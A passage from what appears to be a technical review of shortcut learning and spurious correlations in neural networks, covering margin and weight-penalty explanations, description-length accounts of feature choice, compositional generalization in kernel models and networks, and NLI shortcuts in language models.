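The second bound grows with the whole data set because a classifier that relies on the noisy core feature must memorize a constant fraction of all examples. So if the minority is small enough, the maximum-margin classifier uses the spurious feature. Sagawa and colleagues prove that its worst-group error can then be at least 2/3, which is worse than guessing, but their proof requires the minority to be less than about one example in 2,000.

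Unlike the tasks of Nagarajan and colleagues, this simulation has an unreliable core feature. The core feature is right for 84% of the training examples and the spurious feature for 90%, so using the spurious feature helps in ordinary training. Reweighting the groups to count equally removes this advantage because the spurious feature no longer predicts the label, but the large reweighted models still used it.

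### Why removing data worked better

Another remedy is *subsampling*, which discards examples at random until every group is as small as the smallest one. In the simulation, this leaves 600 examples, half of them in the minority. The spurious rule still gets 300 wrong, but the core rule now gets only about 95 wrong, so the core rule requires less memorization. Reweighting changes neither of the original counts.

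Subsampling worked well in all three tasks, and with it larger models did better on both average and worst-group error. On CelebA, a large model trained on 3.4% of the data had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the best small reweighted model. Their average errors were almost the same, at 11.1% and 11.3%.

In the geometric example, too, extra copies of the minority examples would leave the maximum-margin classifier unchanged. Discarding most of the majority would probably remove its weakest examples, and if all the remaining ones had a strength of at least 1, the best spurious weight would be zero. But the model would never see those difficult examples, which could have taught it more about the core feature.

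### How a penalty on weights creates reliance

Bombari and Mondelli examine ordinary training in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*. They measure reliance by combining the spurious part of one example with the core part of an unrelated one, such as the background from a picture of a boat with the truck from another picture. If x̃ is the unrelated core part, s the original spurious part and y the original label, their measure is

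C = Cov(f(x̃, s), y),

the covariance between the model's output on the combined example and the original label. A model that ignores the spurious part has C = 0.

The main analysis assumes that the label is a linear function of the core part plus noise. A linear model minimizes the squared error plus λ times the squared norm of its weights. Without the penalty, and with more examples than input dimensions, C is zero on average over the label noise. Even a strong correlation then causes no systematic reliance, because the examples that break the correlation are enough to separate the two parts.

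With a penalty, splitting the weight between two correlated inputs is cheaper than putting it all on one. For one core input and one spurious input, each with variance 1, and a correlation of α between them, the formula by Bombari and Mondelli reduces to

C = α²τ / ((1 + τ)² − α²),

where τ is an effective penalty that increases with λ. The table shows the result for α = 0.9.

| Effective penalty τ | Core weight | Spurious weight | C |
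|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.73 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| 10 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

C falls again under a very large penalty, but only because all the weights shrink. The model still relies on the spurious input almost as much as on the core one.

The covariance of the data also affects an upper bound on C, which rises with the largest variance of the spurious part in any direction and falls as the spurious part varies more independently of the core part. Bombari and Mondelli interpret a few directions of large variance as a sign that the spurious part is simple, since a uniform background changes many pixels in the same way. When they evened out the variance of the backgrounds across directions in photographs of boats and trucks, the model relied on the backgrounds less.

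The penalty also causes the trade-off between reliance and ordinary test loss. A small penalty makes the model less sensitive to noise in the labels, which lowers the test loss, but it also increases C. Bombari and Mondelli prove that if the core inputs are uncorrelated with equal variance, and there are enough examples per input, the penalty that minimizes test loss lies in a range where C is positive and still rising with the penalty. So someone who tunes the penalty on data like the training data will choose a model that relies somewhat on the spurious feature.

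Bombari and Mondelli study an over-parameterized model with a layer of fixed random units, many more of them than training examples, and train only the output weights. They prove that its predictions approach those of a linear model with a different penalty. Part of that penalty comes from the nonlinearity of the units and remains even when λ = 0, no matter how many units are added. With tanh units, 800 inputs and 2,000 examples, this part is about 0.05, enough to produce measurable reliance on the spurious feature.

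### How much the margin explains

Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) argue in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* that the preference for large margins causes shortcut learning in tasks where the core feature determines the label. In their main example, the core input equals the label, the spurious input is +10 or −10 and agrees with the label 90% of the time, and the other 298 inputs are noise. A linear model trained on 1,000 examples classified all of them correctly but scored below 40% on test data in which the spurious input agreed with the label only 10% of the time.

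The model favors the spurious input because its larger scale allows a smaller weight. A weight of 0.1 on it gives majority examples a margin of 1, while the core input needs a weight of 1, so the squared norm is 100 times smaller. The model then has to use noise to fit the minority examples. If its noise weights are the sum of the minority examples' noise vectors, each multiplied by that example's label, the minority margins grow in proportion to the number of inputs d. These weights also change the majority margins, but the changes are random and grow only as √d.

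Puli and colleagues prove that the maximum-margin classifier depends more on the spurious input than on the core one when the minority is small enough, there are enough noise inputs and the spurious input is large enough. The classifier is then no more accurate than chance on new minority examples. This conclusion is stronger than that of Nagarajan and colleagues, who prove that the spurious weight is positive but not that it causes errors. Puli and colleagues' result also covers models with fewer parameters than examples, provided that the minority's share shrinks slowly as the data set grows.

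Puli and colleagues propose replacing large margins with uniform ones. A classifier that uses only a perfect core feature can give every example the same margin, but one that uses the spurious feature gives larger margins to the majority. They prove that in their linear task, when there are fewer inputs than examples, a classifier with equal margins on all training examples must ignore both the spurious input and the noise. They therefore design *margin-control* losses, which decrease until the margin reaches a threshold and increase beyond it. One adds a multiple of f(x)² to the logistic loss.

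| Worst-group accuracy | CelebA | Waterbirds | CivilComments (toxic comments) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss, tuned with group labels | 72.8% | 70.8% | 60.1% |
| Four margin-control losses, tuned with group labels | 79.4–82.8% | 75.9–80.5% | 67.8–69.9% |
| Ordinary loss, tuned without group labels | 57.5% | 69.1% | 60.7% |
| Four margin-control losses, tuned without group labels | 70.3–76.7% | 74.5–78.7% | 65.6–67.8% |

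Each figure is an average of only two runs, but every margin-control loss beat the ordinary one on every data set, which is good evidence that margins contribute to the problem. Puli and colleagues also found that changing the combination of step size and weight penalty could improve the ordinary loss's result on CelebA by more than 20 percentage points. They suggest that large values of both stop the margins from growing, though their evidence for this is mainly a comparison of loss curves.

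But even with the best margin-control losses, the worst groups had error rates of about 17% to 30%, so margins are unlikely to be the whole cause. Lim and colleagues controlled the margin and found that models still preferred shortcut features. With labels of +1 and −1, squared loss equals (1 − margin)², so it already penalizes margins above 1. Yet Bombari and Mondelli found that a model trained with squared loss still relied on the spurious feature whenever it also had an explicit or effective penalty on its weights. Uniform margins also guarantee less in an over-parameterized model, which can equalize its training margins through memorization while still relying on the spurious feature.

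### What later work found about model size

Later work does not support a general rule that larger models rely more on spurious features. Pham and colleagues found that, with ordinary training, larger networks had similar or lower worst-group error. Puli and colleagues give an example of a model that fails badly with only 300 parameters for 1,000 examples. Bombari and Mondelli prove a theorem linking over-parameterization to reliance on spurious features, but it compares very wide models with linear regression and does not predict that reliance keeps rising with width.

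A more recent simulation does show harm from additional parameters. In *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026) trained linear classifiers on 1,000 examples with one core input, one spurious input with five times the scale, and a varying number of noise inputs. With more noise inputs, classifiers trained in the ordinary way did worse on data without the spurious correlation, because they had more ways to memorize the minority examples.

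They then applied *whitening*, which removes correlations between inputs and gives every direction the same variance. A spurious input then no longer gains an advantage from being large. Whitening also makes the maximum-margin classifier minimize the average squared margin, subject to every margin being at least 1, which connects it to the uniform margins of Puli and colleagues. With fewer noise inputs than examples, accuracy after whitening was nearly perfect in every group. With more noise inputs than examples, accuracy was lower but still much better than without whitening. For large data sets of this latter kind, formulas by Holstege and colleagues imply that the spurious input contributes only about 2% as much to the score as the core input.

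In this simulation, each added parameter comes with a new noise input, which can only help the model memorize. In a real network, extra units can also improve the representation of the core feature.

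## How the amount of data changes the feature a model uses

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* that collecting more data from the same sources can change which feature a network uses, even though the spurious correlation stays as strong as before. They reason that a larger data set can justify a more complex rule. That rule may be a core rule that replaces a simple shortcut, or a complex shortcut that replaces the core rule.

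### Bits for the model and bits for the labels

Suppose a sender and a receiver both have the training images, but only the sender has the labels. The sender can transmit the labels by first describing a model that predicts them, then adding the information the receiver still needs to recover each label. The total number of bits is the *two-part description length*. Marty and colleagues treat a trained network as if it were the model that minimizes this total.

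The sender describes the model only once, so this cost, L, does not depend on the number of examples N. If the model gives the correct label a probability q, an efficient code needs −log₂ q bits for that label, which is 0.07 bits at q = 0.95 and 4.3 bits at q = 0.05. All examples come from the same distribution, so each label has the same expected cost, and N labels cost N times as much. Part of that cost comes from randomness in the labels that no model can predict. It is the same for every model, so we can leave it out:

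cost to compare = L + N × D,

where D is the average number of excess bits per label, compared with the best possible predictions.

In Waterbirds, a model that uses only the background, and how often each label occurs with it, needs about 1,170 bits to encode the 4,795 training labels, or 0.24 bits each. A model that identified every bird correctly would need no bits for the labels. The total for model and labels would therefore be lower for the bird model only if describing it took less than 1,170 bits more than describing the background model.

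### Two thresholds

Marty and colleagues assume that the data come from several *environments*, such as different hospitals, and that the relation between the spurious feature and the label varies between them. A complex model can infer the environment from the input and then use the spurious feature to predict the label in the way that works in that environment. The table compares such a model with two simpler ones, using invented figures.

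| Examples (N) | Spurious model: 100 + 0.25N | Core model: 1,100 + 0.05N | Model that also infers the environment: 5,100 + 0.01N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 350 | 1,150 | 5,110 |
| 5,000 | 1,350 | 1,350 | 5,150 |
| 20,000 | 5,100 | 2,100 | 5,300 |
| 100,000 | 25,100 | 6,100 | 6,100 |
| 1,000,000 | 250,100 | 51,100 | 15,100 |

The core model takes 1,000 more bits to describe than the spurious model but saves 0.20 bits per label, so it needs fewer bits in total beyond 1,000/0.20 = 5,000 examples. Inferring the environment takes another 4,000 bits and saves another 0.04 bits per label, which reduces the total beyond 4,000/0.04 = 100,000 examples. More data therefore helps the learner drop a simple shortcut at 5,000 examples, but leads it to adopt a complex one at 100,000, which can fail in an environment that was not in the training data.

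The core model may not give the shortest total description at any amount of data. In this case, if describing the core model itself took more than about 4,270 bits, the learner would switch directly from the spurious model to the one that infers the environment, at about 20,800 examples.

Marty and colleagues suggest that limiting the training data can sometimes keep a network robust, because the complex shortcut is then not worth learning. Practitioners would need to know roughly where the upper threshold lies. A network trained on less data may also learn the core feature less accurately.

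### Estimating a model's description length

Writing out a network's weights is a very inefficient way to describe it. *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (Blier and Ollivier, 2018) gives an example in which the weights of a network trained on CIFAR-10 take more than 428 million bits. Sending the 50,000 training labels without any model takes only 166,000 bits.

They obtained much shorter codes with *prequential coding*, which sends the model without sending its weights. The sender and receiver start with identical untrained networks and agree on the training procedure, including the random seed. The sender transmits a first block of labels without using a model, and both sides train on it. The sender then encodes the next block using the trained network's predictions, and both sides retrain on all the labels so far. They repeat this until the receiver has all the labels and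 the same trained network as the sender. For CIFAR-10, encoding the labels this way took 45,300 bits with a network that reached 93% test accuracy.

This total includes the bits for both the labels and the model. To estimate the bits for the model alone, we subtract the number the same labels would take if the receiver had the final network from the start. Suppose each label takes 1 bit for the first 200 examples, 0.5 bits for the next 800 and 0.05 bits from then on. The estimate for the model is then 200 × 0.95 + 800 × 0.45 = 550 bits. On a graph of loss against the number of examples, this is the area between the curve and the final loss. A feature that the network can learn from few examples therefore has a short description length.

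A spurious feature can be harder for a model to extract than the target feature. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) measures this difficulty for pairs of features in the language model GPT-2, using a prequential-style description length in bits. In its sentiment tasks, the spurious feature took between 0.19 and 5.64 times as many bits as the target feature.

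### Coloured digits with watermarks

Marty and colleagues tested their account by training models to classify handwritten digits as "at least 5" or "below 5". In one environment, red digits had the label "at least 5" and green digits had the label "below 5". In the second environment, the colours were reversed. Some images also had a watermark in the last column of pixels, drawn from a separate set of random patterns for each environment. The watermark alone identifies only the environment, but together with the colour it determines the label exactly.

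| | Simple shortcut | Complex shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the best rule using colour alone | 75% | 50% |
| Accuracy of the best rule using the digit alone | 100% | 85% |
| Watermark patterns per environment | None | 50 |
| Predicted change as the data set grows | From colour to digit | From digit to watermark and colour |

To estimate the description length for each feature, they trained networks on data in which they had shuffled all the other features, so that only that feature could predict the label. They measured the number of bits needed to encode each label in the original data. They also included partly trained networks among the candidates, because a rough version of a feature takes fewer bits to describe.

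They then trained networks with two hidden layers of 256 units on ordinary data sets of increasing size. They measured a network's reliance on a feature by scrambling that feature and recording the drop in test accuracy. The switch point was the data set size at which scrambling one feature began to lower accuracy more than scrambling the other.

The predicted and observed switch points were nearly equal, with a correlation of 0.976, across versions of the task that varied the amount of noise and the number of watermark patterns. The networks switched to the digit sooner when the colours were noisier. In the task with the complex shortcut, reliance on the digit peaked at intermediate dataset sizes and declined at larger ones.

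The networks changed features gradually, whereas the account predicts a jump. Marty and colleagues attribute the gradual change to mixed models that use both features, which their list of candidates leaves out. The evidence comes from one small architecture on simple images, because the method requires training many networks from scratch. Within those limits, it shows that learning curves for separate features can predict which feature a network will use when the features compete.

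### Whether networks are optimal compressors

Predicting the switch points well does not show that networks minimize description length. Networks trained in the ordinary way can memorize random labels, and as Blier and Ollivier note, no code can compress such labels by more than a few bits. Memorizing them adds at least about as many bits to the model as it saves on the labels, so minimizing description length does not explain why networks do it.

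Experiments with formal languages (sets of strings defined by exact rules) give more direct evidence. In *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning*, Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024) found that the correct solution for one simple language was not an optimum of the usual training objectives, even with common penalties on the weights. The correct solution was an optimum when they minimized description length instead. In *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025) started networks at perfect solutions and found that standard training moved them away from those solutions.

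These results concern the difference between an exact solution and a good approximation, so networks might still act like compressors when choosing between colour and shape, though learning speed could also explain that choice. Research on in-context learning, in which a model adapts to examples in its input, offers both kinds of explanation for a similar switch between memorizing and generalizing. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) treats the switch as optimal adaptation under computational constraints. *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization* (2024) attributes the switch in a one-layer model to how fast different parts of the network learn. Each part slows the others by reducing the remaining loss.

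The two explanations can make very similar predictions about spurious features. Suppose the core feature is perfect and the minority shrinks from 10% to 0.1% of the data. The spurious model's excess code length falls from 0.47 to 0.011 bits per label, so the compression account predicts that switching to the core feature will take about 41 times as much data. In LaBonte and Muthukumar's single-unit calculation, which doesn't involve description lengths, the core feature takes about 31 times as many training steps to overtake the spurious one. Each step uses new examples, so the amount of data grows by the same factor. Showing that more predictive shortcuts last longer therefore does little to distinguish the explanations.

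### A cost that depends on the learner

The compression account would explain more if it measured a feature's code length independently of the network whose behaviour it predicts, but in prequential coding the code length depends on the learner. In the earlier parity task, with ten unknown bits out of 30, a learner that solves linear equations can predict every label except when an example adds a new equation. This happens 30 times, so the labels take 30 bits in total. With a ReLU network, each label takes about one bit until the network starts to learn the function, which the five-layer network failed to do.

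Even with a fixed architecture, the length of the code depends on how the network is trained. Blier and Ollivier found that the same type of image network gave a much shorter code when they added data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images) and a layer that normalizes internal signals. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) explicitly includes the training algorithm in its definition of a closely related measure.

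Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) prove in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* that the expected prequential excess is an upper bound on a description length, but that length comes from a code based on how often the training algorithm produces each set of parameters. The proof also needs a condition that they cannot check directly and that fails if the network underfits or memorizes too strongly.

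Marty and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of a feature's complexity depends on the learner, and they equate simplicity with ease of learning. This makes their explanation partly circular, like the one based on ResNet20's parameter counts, although both use separate tests of each feature. Such tests could miss interactions between features, such as the suppression of the core feature in the XOR theorem.

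The estimates may also be too large. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the prequential estimate subtracts one upper bound from another, so it need not be an upper bound on the model's true description length. The paper also develops a more rigorous method, in which a network learns from synthetic data generated by a teacher network, and the code covers only the information needed to select that data. On the paper's data sets, the prequential estimates were typically several times larger than this method's. If the same is true of the coloured digits, an optimal compressor would switch features with several times less data than the networks needed. The close match in the benchmark would then show that the networks' choice of feature follows the description lengths their own training achieves, not the shortest possible ones.

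The experiments that amplified a shortcut support the same conclusion. Making a feature 64 times larger was enough to change which feature the networks favoured, even though it adds only a few bits to the shortest description of a rule that uses the other feature. That rule needs at most a different scale factor.

The model's description length is also constant only if the model stays the same. Blier and Ollivier cite a classical result that, under strong assumptions, the length of the best description of a model with d parameters grows as (d/2)·log₂ N, because more data justifies storing each parameter more precisely. Going from 1,000 to 100,000 examples adds about 3.3 bits per parameter. Finzi and colleagues likewise expect the information in the best model to grow with the data set. The partly trained networks in the benchmark allow for some of this growth, since the preferred version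 of a feature can become more detailed as N increases.

### When the correlation is perfect

More data can correct a shortcut only if some of it contradicts the shortcut. The next table covers a case in which the core model always predicts the label correctly but takes 1,000 more bits to describe than the spurious model. The spurious model needs extra bits to encode each label, and the average number is the binary entropy of the share of examples where the cue is wrong.

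| Minority share | Excess bits per label for the spurious model | Examples needed before the core model is cheaper | Minority examples among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.81 | 1,230 | 308 |
| 5% | 0.29 | 3,490 | 175 |
| 1% | 0.081 | 12,400 | 124 |
| 0.1% | 0.011 | 87,700 | 88 |
| 0% | 0 | Never | None |

Fewer counterexamples are needed to change the feature a model uses when they are rare, because each one is more surprising and takes more bits to encode. But the total amount of data needed rises steeply as they become rarer, and it is infinite when the correlation is perfect, because neither model then needs any extra bits. This is consistent with the earlier experiments, in which networks preferred the easiest of several perfectly predictive cues.

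If the core feature is less reliable than the spurious one, more data strengthens the preference for the spurious one. With a perfect spurious feature and a core model that needs 0.05 excess bits per label, the spurious model's advantage grows from 1,050 bits at 1,000 examples to 6,000 bits at 100,000. Marty and colleagues note that with more diverse training environments, the switch to the core model can happen with less data. In the table, raising the minority share from 0.1% to 1% reduces the data needed by a factor of seven.

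## Shortcuts when familiar parts are combined in new ways

Suppose the Waterbirds training set had no waterbirds on land. A network could still learn about waterbirds from images of them on water, and about land backgrounds from images of landbirds. *Compositional generalization* means responding correctly to combinations such as a waterbird on land, whose parts appeared in training but never together.

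The word "compositional" can describe three different things:

- A compositional *target function* is built from smaller functions, as in the definition of compositional sparsity.
- A compositional *input representation* encodes the parts separately, for example with some units for the bird and others for the background. Researchers also call such a representation *disentangled*.
- A compositional *test split* withholds some combinations from training and tests the model on them.

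Learning a compositional target doesn't imply being able to generalize to new combinations of familiar parts. For instance, a network can learn the target from examples of every combination, in which case the test contains no new combinations.

### Adding up familiar combinations

In *When Does Compositional Structure Yield Compositional Generalization?*, Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024) study *kernel models*, which compute fixed features of the input and train only the output weights. A kernel model's output for a new input is a weighted sum of the input's similarities to the training examples. Lippl and Stachenfeld assume that the similarity of two inputs depends only on how many parts they share, so a red circle is as similar to a blue circle as to a red square. They show that very wide networks with random weights preserve this property.

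For inputs with two parts, z₁ and z₂, the model's answer to a training example is

f₁(z₁) + f₂(z₂) + f₁₂(z₁, z₂).

The last term, f₁₂, is specific to the combination and lets the model fit any training labels. But a new combination shares at most one part with any training example, so the model has no value for f₁₂ and can only add f₁ and f₂. When inputs have more than two parts, the model also adds a value for each smaller combination that occurred in training. Lippl and Stachenfeld call this *conjunction-wise additivity*.

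The next table shows what additivity permits and rules out. In the addition task, each symbol stands for a number the model must infer, and the answer is the sum. In the equivalence task, A, B and C belong to one group and D, E and F to another, and the answer is +1 for two items from the same group and −1 otherwise. If the training data show that A = B, B = C, D = E, E = F and B ≠ E, the four equivalence answers below follow logically.

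| New input for addition | Right answer | New input for equivalence | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 3 | A and C | +1 |
| 3 and 4 | 7 | D and F | +1 |
| 1 and 4 | 5 | A and F | −1 |
| 3 and 2 | 5 | D and C | −1 |

The top two rows contain the same parts in the same positions as the bottom two, so an additive model's outputs must have the same total in both halves. The correct answers total 10 in each half for addition, but 2 and −2 for equivalence. A kernel model of this kind therefore can't get all four equivalence answers right, or even their signs. It can learn an ordering, though, because it can infer A > C from A > B and B > C by giving every item a rank and subtracting one rank from the other.

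### Memorization leak

Training may not find an additive solution even when one exists. Kernel models trained by gradient descent learn the smallest weights that fit the data, and these usually spread an answer over several features, including the feature for the full combination.

Lippl and Stachenfeld use *salience* to measure how strongly a representation encodes each part and each combination, scaled so that the saliences add up to 1. Suppose each of the two parts has a salience of 0.4 and their combination 0.2, and the training data contain only sums in which one number is zero. To fit 3 + 0 = 3, the model splits the answer between the symbol for 3 and the combination in the ratio 0.4 to 0.2, giving them values of 2 and 1. The symbol for 4 similarly gets 2.67. The model has not learned a value for the combination of 3 and 4, so it answers 3 + 4 with 2 + 2.67 = 4.67 instead of 7.

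This is a *memorization leak*. Lippl and Stachenfeld derive its size for training sets that contain every pair with at least one of p chosen symbols, where both the chosen numbers and the full set average zero. If s is the salience of a single part, the model's answers to new sums are the right ones multiplied by

m = ps / (ps + 1 − 2s).

| Chosen symbols (p) | s = 0.5 | s = 0.4 | s = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
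| 1 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.67 |

The leak shrinks when each symbol has more partners, because the model can reuse the symbol's value in more training examples. It vanishes when s = 0.5, since the representation then doesn't encode the combination. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) reports a compatible result for features that are exact sums of one vector per part, where two combinations for each value of a part are enough for perfect generalization.

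### Shortcut bias

A leak shrinks the answers but keeps them in the right order. Leaving some combinations out of the training data can do more damage, because an irrelevant part may then predict the label.

Lippl and Stachenfeld solve two small tasks exactly, and both can be restated with birds. The margins below are calculated from the saliences above, assuming that images with no part in common have zero similarity. A model trained on one landbird and one waterbird, both on water, classifies a waterbird on land with a margin of 0.67, compared with 1 on its training images. Adding a correctly labelled landbird on land to the training set lowers the margin on the waterbird on land, the only combination still missing, to 0.47. This happens because the background now predicts two of the three training labels, and the model partly relies on it.

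The same effect can reverse the answer in a larger task. Each input has a context and two features. Each feature has six values, three for category 1 and three for category 2. The first feature determines the answer in context 1, and the second determines it in context 2. The hardest version withholds every combination in the last row.

| Category of feature 1 | Category of feature 2 | Combinations per context | Answer in context 1 | Answer in context 2 |
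|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 9 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 9 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 (withheld) | 2 | 1 |

Across all four rows, the context alone carries no information about the answer. Without the last row, the answer matches the number of the context in 18 of the 27 remaining combinations. A rule based on the context alone is therefore right on 67% of the training combinations and wrong on every withheld one.

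The task has an additive solution, in which the pair of context and first feature contributes the right answer in context 1 and zero in context 2, and the pair of context and second feature does the reverse. All these pairs occur in training. Yet the kernel models scored either 100% or 0% on the withheld combinations. Those that failed had large weights on the context and on the full three-part combinations, so they used the shortcut and memorized its exceptions, much like the large reweighted models in Sagawa and colleagues' experiments.

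An easier version withholds four combinations per context instead of nine. The context then predicts the correct answer for 18 of 32 training combinations, or 56%, and a much wider range of models succeeded.

### The effect of nonlinearity and depth

In the hardest version, a model succeeded only if pairs of parts had a high salience relative to single parts. This relative salience depends on the network's depth and type of unit. In random networks with three-part inputs, the salience of single parts falls as layers are added, while the salience of pairs first rises and then falls. The salience of the full combination keeps rising, and Lippl and Stachenfeld prove that in ReLU networks it approaches 1 as depth goes to infinity. In that limit, the network is effectively a lookup table and can't generalize to new combinations. Gaussian units and squared ReLUs give pairs an especially high salience.

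Some depth could therefore help on the context task, but too much would hurt. Depth doesn't help these kernel models on addition, because the solution needs only single parts. Lippl and Stachenfeld tested this prediction in trained convolutional networks by adding fully connected layers before the output, and the deeper networks did worse on new sums.

### How closely trained networks followed the theory

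Lippl and Stachenfeld also built the tasks from real images, with each image category standing for one symbol. They used convolutional networks on pairs or triples of handwritten digits, and residual networks and vision transformers on small photographs. An additive formula described the networks' answers to new combinations well, although the architectures did not require the answers to be additive.

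On the addition task, answers to new sums were too small by a roughly constant factor, as predicted, though the relationship was noisier for the residual networks and transformers. The factor moved closer to 1 when the training set covered more combinations, and also when the digits were further apart, which makes it harder for local filters to encode them jointly. The effect of distance was much weaker in the transformers. On the context task, the networks did better than chance on the easier versions and worse than chance on the hardest, which is what a context shortcut would produce.

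The theory did not give accurate numbers for these networks. It assumes fixed features, but the saliences changed substantially during training. The theory also did poorly on a collection of 1,800 models trained to produce disentangled representations of simple shapes. Their representations were only partly compositional, and the measured salience did not predict their errors on addition.

Networks that learn features can also overcome the additive limit. When Lippl and Stachenfeld trained a ReLU network with one hidden layer from very small initial weights, it solved the equivalence task, while the same network with large initial weights failed. The small-weight network reused one hidden unit for several equivalent pairs and gave equivalent items identical weights, so a unit that had learned A = B and B = C also responded correctly to the pair A and C. But these feature-learning networks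 still failed the hardest context task, again because of the context shortcut. A network that can learn a non-additive rule may therefore still learn a shortcut instead.

### Separate inputs are not enough

In *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents*, Liang, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained networks to produce an image of a blurred spot from its x and y coordinates, which the networks received through entirely separate units. Training covered every value of x and every value of y but left out a region of the image, such as a square in the centre.

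For positions in that region, the networks drew several spots instead of one. They had superimposed memorized images that shared either the x or the y coordinate with the requested position. The later layers had mixed the two coordinates again. This resembles the additive limit, because the brightness of each pixel is a function of x multiplied by a function of y, and a sum can't reproduce that product.

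Two changes solved the problem, and both led the network to represent each coordinate as a pattern in the image. In the first, Liang and colleagues gave every coordinate value its own image-sized grid of weights and penalized complicated grids, which produced stripe-like patterns. In the second, they added training images of single vertical and horizontal stripes, each showing only one coordinate. With these stripes, the training data needed for images N pixels wide grew in proportion to N, compared with roughly N³ for spots alone. Liang and colleagues describe this as a toy setting and do not claim that the changes work everywhere.

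### More combinations and larger models

More optimistically, Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025) found in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization* that ordinary fully connected networks generalize to new combinations if they are large enough and trained on enough combinations. In their main experiment, each task is a small network whose weights are a weighted sum of up to K matrices, or *modules*, chosen from a fixed set of M. The trained network receives an input and a description of the task, and has to reproduce the small network's output. In a second experiment, it has to choose the best moves in a grid world for a given combination of preferences.

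With 16 modules and up to three per task, large networks explained 95% to 100% of the variation in the outputs of unseen tasks. The result depended only slightly on whether the description listed the modules directly, put them into words or gave examples of the task. In the grid world, accuracy was 82% to 92%. The number of training tasks needed grew more slowly than the number of possible tasks, and transformers needed fewer training tasks than fully connected networks.

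Redhardt and colleagues also prove that a ReLU network can approximate all the tasks in the main experiment to within an error of ε using on the order of

1/√ε + M

units, if the size of the small networks is fixed. The construction first adds up the chosen modules and then multiplies the resulting weights by the inputs. It gets each product from two squares, since ab = ((a + b)² − (a − b)²)/4, and approximates each square with about 1/√ε straight pieces. For tasks that combine six modules, going from 16 to 32 modules raises the number of possible choices from 8,008 to 906,192, but only doubles the M term. The compositional solution is thus far smaller than a table of all tasks. As Redhardt and colleagues acknowledge, the theorem does not show that gradient descent will find it.

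Even listing the modules directly did not guarantee that a network would generalize. In smaller networks that failed to do so, a linear readout could no longer recover the modules from the deeper layers, which fits the findings of Liang and colleagues.

### Gaps that coverage conditions miss

The scaling result requires that every module appear in some training task and that the modules not split into groups that never mix. To see why mixing matters, suppose each task adds two numbers, with A and B paired only with C and D, and E and F only with G and H. Raising A and B by 1 and lowering C and D by 1 leaves every training sum unchanged but changes A + G, so the training data cannot determine that sum. Generalization dropped sharply when Redhardt and colleagues violated either condition, and noticeably when a few modules were very rare.

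However, the hardest context task meets both conditions. Every context and every feature value occurs in training, and shared combinations connect them all. The conditions therefore don't prevent a gap in the training combinations from creating a spurious correlation. Withholding combinations at random is unlikely to create a strong one, which may partly explain why scaling worked so well in these experiments. Some systematic gaps are harmless too, since the networks generalized when every training task had to include at least one of a few popular modules.

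In the hardest context task, more images of the same 54 combinations would not rule out the shortcut, because a rule that follows the context and memorizes 18 exceptions already fits all of them. The convolutional networks trained on 30,000 examples in every version of the task, but they did worse than chance when those examples covered 54 combinations and better than chance when they covered 64.

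## Shortcuts in language models and tool-using agents

Most of the networks discussed so far choose from a small, fixed set of labels. A large language model instead learns to predict the next *token* (a word or part of a word) in a collection of text. Each prediction is still a classification, with every token in the vocabulary as a possible label, and the usual loss extends the logistic loss to many labels. The arguments about low-degree signals and gradient starvation could therefore apply to language models too.

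Explanations of shortcut learning are harder to test in language models and tool-using agents. Without a fixed label set, the same property of a prompt can be spurious for one question and essential for another, so the data do not divide neatly into majority and minority groups. The training data are vast and often secret, so researchers usually cannot measure how well a cue predicted the right answer. Many models also write out intermediate reasoning or call tools before they answer, and a shortcut can affect one of these steps without changing the final answer. In reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good responses it generates, the correlations in the training data also depend on the model's own behaviour.

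### Answering without the premise

In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise (entailment), contradicts it or does neither (neutral). Román Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, trained ELECTRA-Small, a small pre-trained language model, on about 550,000 such pairs whose premises are image captions. The model classified 89.4% of new pairs correctly. When trained only on the hypotheses, it still scored 61.6%, compared with 33.3% for guessing.

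The hypotheses reveal so much about their labels because crowd workers wrote them to fit a given label. Negating a caption is an easy way to contradict it, and every training hypothesis that contains "nobody is" is labeled a contradiction, as are 86% of those that contain "is sleeping". Broad words such as "animal" point to entailment, and phrases about intentions, such as "going to", point to neutral.

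This test can detect a spurious correlation in the data, but not whether a model trained on both sentences relies on it. Such a model could get the same examples right by comparing the two sentences, so the test does not support Román Jaimes's claim that any accuracy between 33.3% and 61.6% probably comes from spurious correlations.

In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (2022), Srikanth and Rudinger tested whether NLI models ignore the premise. They took examples that simpler models could classify from the hypothesis or from word patterns, and rewrote the premise so that a different label became correct. A model that relied only on the hypothesis would keep giving the old label. RoBERTa, a larger language model trained on both sentences, gave the new label 76–90% of the time for five of the six possible label changes, but only 42% of the time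 when the label changed from neutral to entailment. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) covers more tasks and finds that reliance on partial inputs depends on the task and the data.

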